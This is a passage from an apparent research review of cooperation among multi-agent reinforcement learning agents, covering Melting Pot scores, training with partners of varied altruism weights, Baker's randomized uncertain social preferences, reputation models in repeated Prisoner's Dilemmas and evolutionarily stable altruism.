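The test partners came from Melting Pot, a suite of games for measuring how agents perform with unfamiliar players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the suite, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. The suite separates the physical game, called the substrate, from the players in it. Agents can train in the substrate without limit. A scenario then places them in the same substrate with a background population of bots they have not encountered before.

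Each matrix game has ten scenarios with one bot apiece:

- The first three bots are a steady cooperator, a steady defector, and one that may be either.
- Two "grim" bots cooperate until the learner has defected once, or twice, and then defect for the rest of the episode.
- Two play tit-for-tat, which copies the learner's last move, and one of these also defects unprovoked now and then.
- One cooperates for three rounds and defects from then on.
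- Two start by defecting and switch to tit-for-tat once the learner defects against them, again with and without occasional lapses.

Six of the ten therefore respond to the learner's behaviour. The mushroom game has only four scenarios, in which one or several copies of the learner play with either cooperators or defectors.

To compare results across scenarios, the researchers rescale an agent's return R:

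score = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

R_worst and R_best are the lowest and highest returns among the agents in the comparison. Two reference agents usually mark these ends of the scale. One acts at random, and the other, the exploiter, is a selfish agent that trains directly on the test scenario. The final score is the average over a game's scenarios.

Agapiou and colleagues point out weaknesses in the scale. In some scenarios the exploiter did no better than the random agent. In Coins, the random agent lost so many points that every trained agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. A score near 1 means only that an agent did about as well as the best agent tested, which may itself have played badly.

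The score also excludes the partner's return, so a learner that defects against a steady cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets full credit. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the bots' returns to detect harm to partners, but Madhushani and colleagues report only the learner's results.

### What the learner picked up from its partners

In Stag Hunt, cooperating means joining a hunt that earns a reward only if the partner joins too. The agents without orientations all learned to defect by playing safe. The best response to such partners is never to hunt, so the learner trained with them defected whoever its partner was. The oriented partners included both hunters and non-hunters. Playing safe earned the learner 2 with either kind, while hunting earned it 4 with a hunter and 0 with a non-hunter, so it gained by telling them apart. In the tests, the learner trained with oriented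 partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors.

A short calculation shows how the angles could produce both kinds of partner. At all four angles, the best reply to hunting is to hunt and the best reply to playing safe is to play safe, just as for a selfish player. The angle changes how much trust a hunter needs. An agent at θ should hunt if it expects its partner to do so with a probability above

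1 / (2 · (1 + tan θ))

This is 68% at −15°, 50% at 0°, 18% at 60° and 11% at 75°. Early in training, when everyone plays roughly at random, the agents at 60° and 75° already have reason to hunt and the one at −15° does not. Peysakhovich and Lerer's result for prosocial agents in stag hunts works the same way.

In Chicken, the agents without orientations learned to mix cooperating and defecting. The learner trained with them also learned a mixture, but did not adjust it to its partner. The partners with orientations were easier to tell apart, since some mostly cooperated and others mostly defected. The learner trained with these partners tended to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, which is the best reply to each.

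In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both learners defected against every test partner. A selfish player has a reason to cooperate in this game only if its partner will respond in later rounds, and none of the frozen partners did. Under the weighted sum, cooperation is dominant for partners at 60° and 75°, and defection is dominant for partners at −15° and 0°. Partners that follow these incentives make the same choice whatever the learner does, so the learner's best response is always to defect.

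That policy earns little with a partner who reciprocates. Over 40 rounds with a grim bot that permanently stops cooperating after one defection, an agent that always defects earns 5 once and 1 in each later round, or 44 in total. An agent that always cooperates earns 120. Both totals ignore the small mixing from the starting tokens. The learner could not discover this in training because no partner ever stopped cooperating in response to a defection.

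Adding more angles would not obviously have helped. Between 14° and 34°, where the game becomes Chicken, a partner has a reason to cooperate with defectors and defect on cooperators, which is the reverse of reciprocity. With these payoffs, no fixed angle makes it best to match the other player's move within a single round. The target-angle formula can, because at 45° with a strong enough penalty it turns the same dilemma into a stag hunt. Partners trained with that formula might have taught the learner to cooperate, but Madhushani and colleagues did not use it.

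In principle, agents at any angle could have learned to reciprocate through repeated play, because even two selfish players can gain over many rounds by rewarding each other's cooperation. The agents in this experiment did not learn to do this. The failure therefore comes partly from the weighted sum and partly from the behavior that independent learners tend to settle on.

### Earlier checkpoints as extra partners

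Madhushani and colleagues also tried fictitious co-play, a method from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021). In the original experiments, agents had to cook with unfamiliar partners in the game Overcooked. Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents, each only with copies of itself, and saved each one untrained, at half its final reward, and fully trained. A new agent then learned a best response to all 96 frozen versions. Agents trained separately develop different habits, such as which side to pass on in a corridor, and the early versions stand in for less skilled partners.

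Training with the early versions was essential. When paired with a model of human players, the new agent and its partner delivered 10.6 dishes per episode if the agent had trained with early versions as well as finished partners, and 4.7 if it had trained only with finished ones. When paired with an untrained partner, they delivered 8.6 and 1.0 respectively. Varying the partners' network architecture as well brought no further gain.

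This may not carry over to games with conflicting interests. Players in Overcooked share a reward, and *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that shared objectives remove the tension that makes cooperation a problem. The agent must still learn to work around an unskilled cook. In a matrix game, however, an untrained partner collects tokens more or less at random. Against a partner that plays both moves equally often, a selfish player earns on average 2 from either move in Stag Hunt and 2.5 from either move in Chicken, so it has no reason to prefer one move and learns nothing about when to cooperate.

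The table gives every score that Madhushani and colleagues report except the random agent's, which was 0 in every game. "Varied" means partners with different orientations and "selfish" means partners without any. The fifth column of scores is for the selfish partners themselves, tested without a second stage of training.

| Game | Learner with varied partners | Varied, with checkpoints | Learner with selfish partners | Selfish, with checkpoints | Selfish agents, no second stage | Exploiter |
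|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.850 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.668 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.702 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.764 | 0.612 | 0.846 | 0.660 | 0.900 |

### Large changes in behaviour, small changes in score

Training against varied partners gave the learner a higher score than training against selfish partners in two of eight comparisons, both by small margins. These were Stag Hunt, by 0.020, and the mushroom game, by 0.007, both without checkpoints. Also without checkpoints, the learner scored lower with varied partners in Chicken, by 0.049, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, by 0.039. With checkpoints, varied partners led to lower scores in all four games.

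Madhushani and colleagues observe that in every game at least one best-response learner beat the selfish agents that had no second stage. Stag Hunt was the only game in which the best of these learners had trained with varied partners. In the other three games, a learner trained with varied partners and no checkpoints scored lower than those selfish agents.

The differences are also hard to separate from chance. Each score rests on three training runs, and the table has no error bars. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a rough idea of the noise. All the best-response learners defected against every test partner, so their scores should have been nearly equal, yet they range from 0.702 to 0.783, a spread four times the advantage that varied partners gave in Stag Hunt. Madhushani and colleagues call this surprising and leave it for later work. They recorded a move as cooperation whenever an agent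 held more green tokens than red, so learners recorded as defecting may still have differed in how strongly they committed to it or how fast they collected tokens.

The Stag Hunt result still deserves some weight because the scores and the observed behaviour agree. A learner that hunts with hunters should score higher than one that always plays safe. However, the gain closed only about 15% of the gap between the learner trained with selfish partners and the exploiter. One reason may be that the learner occasionally hunted with partners who never did. Madhushani and colleagues argue that this did not lower its score, since cooperating with a defector gives the same payoff as defecting against one, but in their payoff matrix cooperating gives 0 and defecting gives 2.

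Their explanation for Chicken is that most of the test bots defected often, and that the learner trained with selfish partners did better with bots that cooperated about 40% of the time. Some of those bots may have defected because the learner provoked them. The grim and tit-for-tat bots all start by cooperating. A learner that does the opposite of its partner will defect on a grim bot and earn 5 once, then get 2 per round for cooperating while the bot always defects. Steady cooperation would have earned 3 per round. The same habit works well with tit-for-tat, because the two players take turns defecting and the learner averages 3.5. The learner could not have learned this difference in training, because its partners did not retaliate.

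The Prisoner's Dilemma scores look high for a policy that Madhushani and colleagues describe as a failure. The learner trained with varied partners averaged 0.738 over all ten scenarios. Even if it got a full score in the four where the bot ignores what it does, it must have averaged at least 0.56 in the other six. Yet by the payoffs above, always defecting on a grim bot earns little more than a third of what steady cooperation earns. The scores are probably high because the exploiter was a poor standard. It is a selfish learner too, and if it did not learn lasting cooperation with the reciprocators, an agent that always defects would appear to lose less than it really did.

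In the mushroom game, adding checkpoints raised the score from 0.619 to 0.764 with varied partners and from 0.612 to 0.846 with selfish ones. Madhushani and colleagues conclude that training with less proficient partners helped the learner. Variety in skill mattered much more in that game than variety in orientation. In the matrix games, checkpoints lowered the score in five of six comparisons, which is consistent with the idea that learners gain little there from partners that move at random.

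### Measuring how different the partners are

The study of population diversity by McKee, Leibo and colleagues also shows that more varied behaviour does not always bring better returns. To compute expected action variation, their measure of how differently agents behave, they run episodes with each population and save a sample of the situations. They then present every agent with these situations, record how often it picks each action, and measure how much these frequencies differ between each pair of agents.

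This measure works in any game with a fixed list of actions, but, as McKee, Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, different actions can lead to the same result. For example, two agents may walk around opposite sides of a wall and collect the same apple. The extra variety the researchers measured in populations with mixed orientations could therefore include differences that don't matter to anyone else in the game. For this reason, Madhushani and colleagues chose measures specific to each game. One is a partner's share of green tokens, which directly determines what the learner earns, so the learner has a reason to respond to differences in that share.

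Whether varied partners help also depends on the game. McKee, Leibo and colleagues found no gain from larger populations in HarvestPatch. In Overcooked, however, the average return with strangers rose from 199.5 for agents trained alone to 302.9 for agents trained in populations of eight. In Traffic Navigation, where eight players try to reach their goals without colliding, the figures were 56.8 and 58.8, a difference no larger than chance would produce. An Overcooked agent has to adapt to its one partner's habits to earn anything, so experience with many habits is useful. In HarvestPatch an agent can collect apples greedily whoever the others are, so variety among partners need not change its best response. McKee, Leibo and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it matches what happened to the learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

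### Partners that respond

The Prisoner's Dilemma result is an extreme case of a known problem with best-response training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that a single best response to a whole population tends to become a "static generalist policy" that does not adapt to the partner. Some remedies it reviews give the agent an estimate of its partner's type, while others choose a strategy from a library based on the partner's recent actions. These could help in Stag Hunt or Chicken, where the best move depends on the partner. They would not have helped the learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because always defecting was the best response to every partner it trained with.

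More partners of the same sort would not have helped either, because the learner needs partners whose later behaviour depends on its own. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on a set of partners and then samples new partners from it. It reports better results than fictitious co-play with the same original set. If all the original partners are unconditional, however, the sampled ones are likely to be unconditional too.

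*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) provides evidence that training with a mixture of partners can lead to cooperation if some of them adapt. Agents play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma against a pool of other learning agents and simple opponents that follow random lookup tables. Agents trained with this mixed pool learned to cooperate under two different learning algorithms, while agents trained only with another learner ended in mutual defection.

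The experimenters trace the effect in three steps, each with ten random seeds. An agent trained against the simple opponents learns to identify its opponent within an episode and move to the best response. Because this adaptability makes it exploitable, a second agent trained against a frozen copy of it learns to extort it, taking a larger share of the reward. When two such extorters play each other and keep learning, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The partners in this pool differ in strategy but not in how much they value others' rewards, so the result doesn't show what varied orientations would add. It does suggest that what the frozen partners of Madhushani and colleagues lacked was the ability to change their behaviour under pressure.

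Another approach is to change the orientation of the tested agents instead of their training partners. Agapiou and colleagues trained some agents on a team reward, the average reward of all players, and tested them with unfamiliar agents from the suite. These prosocial agents did worse than selfish ones over the whole suite, but they did best in the matrix versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt and in open Harvest. In Cleanup, they were the only agents clearly better than random. The researchers ran each method three times without careful tuning and warn against reading the results as a ranking. They conclude that to do well throughout the suite, an agent would have to balance self-interest and prosociality according to circumstances. A fixed weight cannot do this by itself. Other researchers have instead drawn new weights every episode and partly hidden them, so that agents have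 to learn during play whose interests they share.

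## Weights redrawn every episode and only partly visible

The selfish learner in the last experiments defected on every partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even those that would have repaid cooperation. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents that do reciprocate. Baker's method, RUSP, gives agents new altruism weights in every episode and shows them the weights only with random noise added. Baker then tested the trained agents in the original game, without altruism weights.

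### Random groups and noisy readings

At the start of each episode, the training program splits the agents into groups, choosing with equal probability among all the ways to write the number of agents as a sum of whole numbers. Two agents therefore form a pair in half of the episodes and stay separate in the other half. Three agents form a trio in a third of the episodes, a pair with one agent left over in another third, and stay separate in the rest.

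For each agent, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 for the agent's own reward and another for the reward of each other member of its group. It then divides these numbers by their sum to get the agent's weights. In a pair, for example, if the program draws 0.8 for an agent's own reward and 0.4 for its partner's, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The program draws both numbers the same way, so in half of all pairings the agent values its partner's reward above its own. Agents give no weight to the rewards of agents in other groups.

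Each agent receives a noisy reading of every weight, including the weights between other agents. The program draws the size of the noise separately for each agent and each weight, between zero and a ceiling, σ_max. An agent can see how noisy its own readings are, but not how noisy the others' are. Suppose an agent has to tell from a single reading whether a partner weight is 0 or 0.5, both equally likely. It can get this right 99% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 69% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.5.

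McKee and colleagues gave each agent one fixed orientation. Baker's agents use a policy that takes the noisy weights as an input, so the same network can act selfishly in one episode and generously in the next. The range of training episodes includes the original game, where every agent values only its own reward and sees the weights without noise, so Baker can test the agents on that game without retraining them.

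### When cooperation pays in a pair

In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. Cooperating thus costs a player 2 and gives its partner 4, whatever the partner does. An agent that puts a weight of q on its partner's reward and 1 − q on its own gains

4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2

by cooperating. Cooperation is dominant when q is above 1/3 and defection is dominant when it is below. In the weighted-sum form, the threshold is an orientation of about 27°. There is no range of angles in which the game turns into Chicken, as there was with the payoffs of Madhushani and colleagues.

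Baker doesn't report how often q exceeds 1/3, but we can calculate it from the sampling rule. q exceeds 1/3 when the agent's draw for its partner is more than half its draw for itself, which happens in three quarters of cases. Since half of the episodes leave the two agents ungrouped, cooperation is dominant for an agent in three eighths of all episodes. A learner therefore regularly meets both friends and foes, and often cannot tell from its readings which it is facing.

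The partner's behaviour can help the agent infer its own weights, because grouping is mutual. If the partner cares about the agent, the two must be in the same group, so the agent probably cares about the partner too. The table, also calculated for this report, shows how much a single move can reveal to an agent whose readings are too noisy to use. It gives the agent's expected gain from cooperating in the next round. In this calculation, the partner sees its own weights perfectly and plays its dominant move, and the program draws the two agents' weights independently.

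| What the agent has seen | Chance that they are grouped | Expected weight on partner | Expected gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Partner cooperated | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Partner defected | 1/5 | 0.1 | −1.4 |

The agent should defect at first and then copy its partner, a strategy known as suspicious tit-for-tat. It has a reason to do this even if it ignores all later rounds, because its partner's move is evidence about the agent's own interests.

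Once some agents copy their partners, selfish agents also have a reason to cooperate. A selfish agent that cooperates with a copier gives up 2 now and receives 4 in the next round if there is one. Baker's training episodes continue after each round with probability 0.9, so the agent can expect to receive 3.6 on average. However, if selfish agents cooperate too, cooperation becomes weaker evidence of friendship, and the numbers in the table no longer hold. The calculation shows how reciprocity could get started, but the policies that agents settle on may be more complicated.

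### Reciprocity between two players

Baker trained two agents in this game with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization. The agents had a memory and could see both players' last moves. They could also see the current round number, but not when the episode would end. In the tests, each game lasted ten rounds, and Baker averaged the results over ten training runs.

Agents trained without the random weights ended up always defecting, as expected. Agents trained with them learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, and did so sooner when σ_max was higher. To test whether these agents cooperated regardless of what their partner did, Baker also paired them with two scripted partners, one that always defected and one that always cooperated, and they defected more often against the first.

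Baker then varied how equally the grouped agents shared rewards. With "hard" preferences, each agent in a pair gives almost exactly half its weight to the other. Agents with hard preferences and no noise never learned to reciprocate. This may be because an agent that can see whether it is in a pair has no need to watch its partner. By the formula above, an agent in a pair has a q of 0.5 and should always cooperate, while an ungrouped agent has a q of 0 and should always defect. Adding noise produced reciprocity even with hard preferences, and more noise produced it faster.

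Baker also tested whether it matters that the agents receive different readings of the weights. When both agents received identical noisy readings, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up always defecting. When the readings differed but were equally noisy, the agents learned to cooperate with each other, but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Agents reciprocated most strongly under the full method, in which one agent can be much better informed than the other. This supports the idea that agents learn to reciprocate because a partner's moves contain information. If both have the same readings, neither can learn anything about the weights from the other's behaviour.

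One result fits this explanation less well. When the weights varied over the whole range, agents could learn to reciprocate without any noise, although less reliably. Those agents knew all the weights, so they had nothing to find out about each other's preferences. Perhaps habits learned with one set of weights carried over to others, since a single network has to handle them all, but Baker did not test this.

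Training also depended on the more ordinary technique of sometimes replacing an agent with an earlier version of itself, with a 10% chance in each episode. Baker found that this greatly stabilized reciprocity. Earlier versions behave differently from the current one, so they also give the learner a reason to watch what its partner does.

### Doubts about a rival's preferences

Economists had already shown that a small doubt about whether a rival is selfish can lead selfish players to cooperate. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied games in which both players know the number of rounds. If each is certain that the other is selfish, both defect in every round. They defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Their moves in the round before therefore cannot affect the last one, so they defect there too, and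 the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

In Kreps and colleagues' first model, one player assigns a small probability δ to its rival being able to play only tit-for-tat. A selfish rival then benefits from imitating tit-for-tat, because an unprovoked defection would reveal that it is selfish, and both players would defect from then on. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper bound that does not depend on the length of the game.

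Baker's payoffs, divided by two, satisfy the model's conditions, so the selfish rival certainly plays tit-for-tat as long as more than 8/δ + 2 rounds remain, or 82 rounds if δ is 10%. Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are loose, so cooperation may well last longer, but the result does not guarantee cooperation in a ten-round game like Baker's tests.

Their second model is closer to RUSP, because the players are uncertain about each other's preferences. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. Kreps and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds, and in which any earlier defection shows that the defector is selfish and ends the cooperation. This requires uncertainty about both players, since a player known to be selfish has no reputation to protect. Other equilibria have no lasting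 cooperation, so the uncertainty makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model in a laboratory and judged it a good predictor of people's behaviour.

In Baker's game, unlike Kreps and colleagues', the agents never know which round is the last. With a 0.9 chance of another round, a selfish agent that always cooperates with a grim partner can expect 20 points. If it defects in the first round, it gets 4 and then nothing. Two selfish agents can therefore sustain cooperation even when each knows the other is selfish. But selfish learners seldom discover this, because a partner that always defects gives them no reason to try cooperating. Uncertainty about the partner makes cooperation rational for selfish players in Kreps and colleagues' game, whereas in Baker's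 it seems mainly to get learners to try reciprocity in the first place.

This helps to answer a referee who asked, in the NeurIPS (2020) reviews of Baker's paper, why agents still cooperate in the tests, where each can see that both are selfish. If both have learned to reciprocate, neither gains by defecting. The referee suggested a different explanation: an agent cannot see how noisy its partner's readings are, so it cannot rule out that those readings still indicate that the two are a team.

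Kreps and colleagues show that this kind of doubt can be enough to sustain cooperation between perfectly rational players. In one of their examples, a player knows that its rival is selfish, but the rival isn't sure that the player knows. The rival keeps cooperating, hoping to deceive the player, and the player goes along because it benefits too. It is unknown whether Baker's networks represent anything like this. They may simply be poorly trained for the test conditions. If σ_max is 0.5, for instance, both agents see a given weight with noise below 0.05 in only 1% of episodes.

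Baker later noted informally that agents generally do better if told their readings are very noisy, even when the readings are exact and show no altruism. We would expect this if agents rely more on their partner's behaviour when they trust their readings less.

### Uncertainty that lowers cooperation

Uncertainty about interests does not always help. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) studied agents that were unsure which game they were playing. Two players each have four coins and either keep them or invest them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor f and splits the result equally. If f is below 1, investing wastes coins. Between 1 and 2, the game is a social dilemma, and above 2 an investor profits whatever the other player does. During training, f varied between 0.5 and 3.5, and in the uncertain condition each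 agent saw f with noise of standard deviation 2.

The table shows how often agents invested in the social dilemma at f = 1.5 and in the cooperative game at f = 3.5.

| Condition | f = 1.5 | f = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Noise | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Noise, with reputations | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Noise, with self-play reward | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Noise cut cooperation sharply, even where investing was best for everyone. The contrast with Baker's results is probably because agents in the basic setup of Orzan and colleagues received only a reading of f as input. They could not see their partners' earlier moves, so they could not learn from or respond to them. Investment rose when each agent could also see whether its partner had a good or bad reputation. It rose further when, instead of seeing reputations, agents got an extra reward based on how they would do against a copy of themselves.

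The experiments in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* support the same conclusion. In a further test, the experimenters told each learner at the start of the episode whether its opponent was another learner or scripted, and, if scripted, exactly which script it followed. The learners then fell back to mutual defection, although the pool of opponents was as varied as before. Without this information, the learners were uncertain about a rival's strategy, as in Kreps and colleagues' first model, whereas Baker's agents were uncertain about preferences. Both groups had to infer from behaviour whom they were dealing with.

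### Reputation among three players

Baker used three agents in a larger version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two agents drawn at random played while the third watched. Each agent had a random code that identified it throughout an episode, and episodes lasted 20 rounds on average.

In one test, Baker replaced an agent with a script that either always cooperated or always defected. The agent under test only watched until the final round, when it played against the script for the first time. Agents trained with noisy weights defected much more often against the defector than against the cooperator. This is indirect reciprocity, since they responded to how their opponent had treated somebody else. Selfish agents did not learn it, and neither did agents trained with random weights but no noise.

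A harder test checked whether an agent could keep track of two others. The agent first played several rounds with another RUSP agent, then watched that partner play a constant defector, and finally played with both. Ideally, it would cooperate with its earlier partner and defect against the defector. In some training runs, agents cooperated with their earlier partner up to 60% more than with the defector, but they were far from consistent. Only agents that had trained with noise and with frequent appearances by past versions showed any sign of this ability. This test is weaker evidence of reputation than the first one, because the agent can judge its earlier partner from direct experience.

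Baker later tried negative weights, so that some agents gained from others' losses, and reports that reputations then emerged much more stably, but gives no figures. This seems plausible, because recognizing an opponent that gains from hurting you matters more than recognizing one that is merely selfish.

### Pairs and outcasts

In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents either chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. If an agent's choice isn't returned, it loses 2 and the agent it chose gains 1. Once pairs have formed, an agent can gain by betraying its partner. If Alice leaves Bob to pair with Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, she gets 2 points from the new pair and 1 for Bob's unreturned choice.

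Selfish agents never formed pairs and earned 0. Early in training, when everyone chooses at random, only a quarter of choices are returned, so an agent that chooses somebody loses 1 point on average. Sitting out is better, and once everybody sits out, no agent can gain by choosing somebody. Random weights can break this deadlock. In a group of two, an agent with a weight above 2/3 on its partner benefits from choosing the partner even if the choice isn't returned. Under the sampling rule, a quarter of draws give an agent such a weight.

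Agents trained with RUSP formed pairs, and most pairs lasted for nearly the whole episode, especially when training had included noise. Pairs were also more stable with random grouping than when Baker gave every agent some weight on every other agent. This makes sense because the best arrangement in the game is two pairs and one outsider, and the sampling rule produces this grouping in one of every seven episodes.

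Oasis is a physics-based world with three agents and one source of food. An agent earns 1 point for every step it stays alive and loses 100 points when it dies, and is then out of play for 100 steps. Each step, an agent loses 1 unit of health, and the food restores a total of 2.1 to 2.7 units, split among the agents eating it. Three agents that share the food equally each get at most 0.9 units, so they all slowly starve, but two can live on it indefinitely. Agents can also attack each other, which takes away 5 units of the victim's health.

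Among selfish agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly. Agents trained with RUSP earned more and died less often, but when the weights were noisy, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker interprets this as two agents forming a team and keeping the third away from the food. This cooperation helps the team survive at the outsider's expense, and a referee asked in what sense it counted as a good solution.

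The evidence from Oasis is also less certain than the rest. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, rewards and deaths looked much the same under every training condition in the version the referees read. The improvement appears in the final version. Even in that version, agents that Baker trained in fixed teams of two against one controlled the food more reliably and earned more, so the RUSP agents had not learned the best team strategy available. They also needed many training iterations before they formed teams, and every thousand iterations took about 3.8 million episodes.

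### Harvest, Cleanup and the limits of the tests

In an appendix, Baker applies the method to Harvest and Cleanup. Selfish agents did badly in both games, while RUSP agents reached collective returns that Baker calls comparable to those of earlier methods. Baker did not compare the methods directly because the earlier work used different learning algorithms. The noise made no difference in these games, and random weights that the agents could see exactly were enough. Baker doesn't explain why, but the main obstacle in these games may be discovering that cleaning or restraint brings any benefit, which agents with generous weights can do without being uncertain about their partners.

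Baker reports only the collective return for these games. A referee asked whether a few agents were doing all the cleaning, which a measure of equality would have shown.

The tests don't show how well the agents would do with unfamiliar partners. In nearly all of them, the partners were copies of the agent or scripts that always made the same move. Baker never paired the agents with separately trained ones, or with scripts that retaliate or forgive, such as the Melting Pot bots that defeated Madhushani and colleagues' learner. An agent that cooperates with its copies and punishes constant defectors would probably do better with those bots than that learner did, but its habits might also clash with theirs. Baker notes that a single mistake can lock tit-for-tat players into endless defection.

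Baker also tested a narrow range of conditions, with at most five agents in the matrix games and Oasis, a single set of Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, and selfish agents as the only baseline. Two referees were willing to call the paper groundbreaking, while two thought it was not ready for publication. The meta-reviewer recommended accepting it but asked for a theoretical basis and noted that the experiments did not thoroughly test the method's robustness.

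### One policy for many preferences

Training one policy on randomly drawn reward weights has since become common in simulated driving. In *TerraTransfer* (2026), a single network controls every vehicle, and each vehicle gets new weights in every episode for goals such as comfort, speed and staying in lane. The network takes the weights as input, as in Baker's method, but they describe driving preferences rather than how much a driver values other drivers' rewards, and each vehicle sees its own weights exactly.

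One benefit is that a designer can choose a type of behaviour after training. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a policy on ten such weights and obtained aggressive, normal and cautious drivers by changing only the input. They used these drivers as traffic to test other driving programs, including a policy trained only with copies of itself on a simple fixed reward. In difficult scenarios, that policy scored 59.5 out of 100 in traffic controlled by a policy of its own kind, 44.3 among the cautious drivers and 38.8 among recorded vehicles that do not react.

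Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that agents trained only with copies of themselves adapt too closely to those copies. But some of the agents' decline must come from harder traffic. A simple rule-based program, which had no training partners to adapt to, also fell from 20.5 to 12.1 between the first kind of traffic and the recorded vehicles, a proportionally larger drop. The researchers also didn't test whether a policy trained on varied weights copes better with unfamiliar drivers, which would matter most for methods like Baker's.

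Random weights don't guarantee varied behaviour either. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), vehicles with a very low penalty weight for leaving the road left it more often, but above about 0.25 the weight made no difference. The same can happen with altruism weights. In a single round of Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, the best move changes only at a partner weight of 1/3, so agents with weights of 0.4 and 0.9 both do best by cooperating, and a partner may be unable to tell them apart.

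## Altruism weights shaped by evolution

Selection can also set altruism weights, in place of a designer or a random draw. If agents with more extrinsic reward leave more copies, and the copies inherit their weights, then the outer objective is each agent's own extrinsic reward. A weight therefore spreads only if it helps the agent that carries it, whatever its effect on the group. Altruists give up rewards that selfish agents take, but whether selection eliminates altruism depends on the game, on whether agents can see each other's weights, and on which agents meet.

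Economists modelled the evolution of preferences well before anyone tried evolving them in learning agents. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) explains that economists long took preferences as given, but that over the past three decades some have modelled how they evolve. In these models, individuals choose the actions that best satisfy their preferences, and selection acts on the resulting payoffs. A preference is evolutionarily stable if a population that holds it can resist any small group of newcomers with a different one.

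### Two players whose efforts affect each other

Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, showed that altruism can survive even when selection acts only on individual payoffs. In their model, two players choose efforts x and y and receive the extrinsic payoffs

U₁ = x(m + ky − x) and U₂ = y(m + kx − y)

where m is positive and k lies between −1 and 1. If k is positive, each player's effort makes the other's more productive. The efforts are then strategic complements, meaning that the harder one player works, the more it pays the other to work. If k is negative, the efforts are strategic substitutes, and each player does best to work less when the other works more. 鵜野, in *選好ベースの進化ゲーム*, a review in Japanese that goes through the model and its proofs, notes that the same formulas describe two competing firms. Firms that compete on price have a positive k, and firms that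 compete on quantity have a negative one.

Each player maximizes its own payoff plus the other's payoff multiplied by an altruism weight, which is a for the first player and b for the second. Both players know both weights. The stable weight follows in four steps:

1. The first player maximizes U₁ + aU₂. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives its best effort, x = (m + k(1 + a)y) / 2. In the same way, the second player's best effort is y = (m + k(1 + b)x) / 2.
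2. A small rise in a changes the first player's effort by some amount dx. The second player knows a, so it changes its own effort by dx · k(1 + b) / 2.
3. Both changes affect the first player's extrinsic payoff. Its own change adds (m + ky − 2x) · dx, which by step 1 equals −aky · dx. Its partner's response adds kx · dx · k(1 + b) / 2. At the best weight, the two cancel out, which gives ay = kx(1 + b) / 2.
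4. In a stable population, everyone has the same weight, and that weight is the best one to have. Setting a = b and x = y gives a = k(1 + a) / 2, so a = k / (2 − k).

At k = 0.5, the stable weight is 1/3, an orientation of about 18°. At k = −0.5, it is −0.2, or about −11°, so selection favours players who will accept a small loss to harm their partner.

Bester and Güth modeled preferences as α times a player's own payoff plus 1 − α times its partner's, and found a stable α of (2 − k) / 2 for positive k. At k = 0.5, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, again a ratio of 1/3. But for negative k, they found that pure selfishness is stable. The difference arises because they considered only weights from 0 to 1, so no spiteful newcomer could appear. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, a short comment on their paper, Bolle (2000) discusses envy and malevolence.

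The table gives a player's extrinsic payoff for m = 10, calculated from the formulas above. "Stable" means a weight of 1/3 in the first column of payoffs and −0.2 in the second.

| Own weight, partner's weight | k = 0.5 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, selfish | 44.44 | 16.00 |
| Stable, selfish | 44.63 | 16.07 |
| Selfish, stable | 46.49 | 15.58 |
| Stable, stable | 46.88 | 15.63 |

At k = 0.5, altruism can spread through a mostly selfish population even though an altruist earns less than its selfish partner (44.63 against 46.49). The altruist's success depends on how its payoff compares with that of the whole population, where nearly everyone else earns 44.44. Once altruists are common, they earn 46.88, while a selfish newcomer earns 46.49. Altruism raises the altruist's payoff because the partner sees that the altruist will work harder and works harder too.

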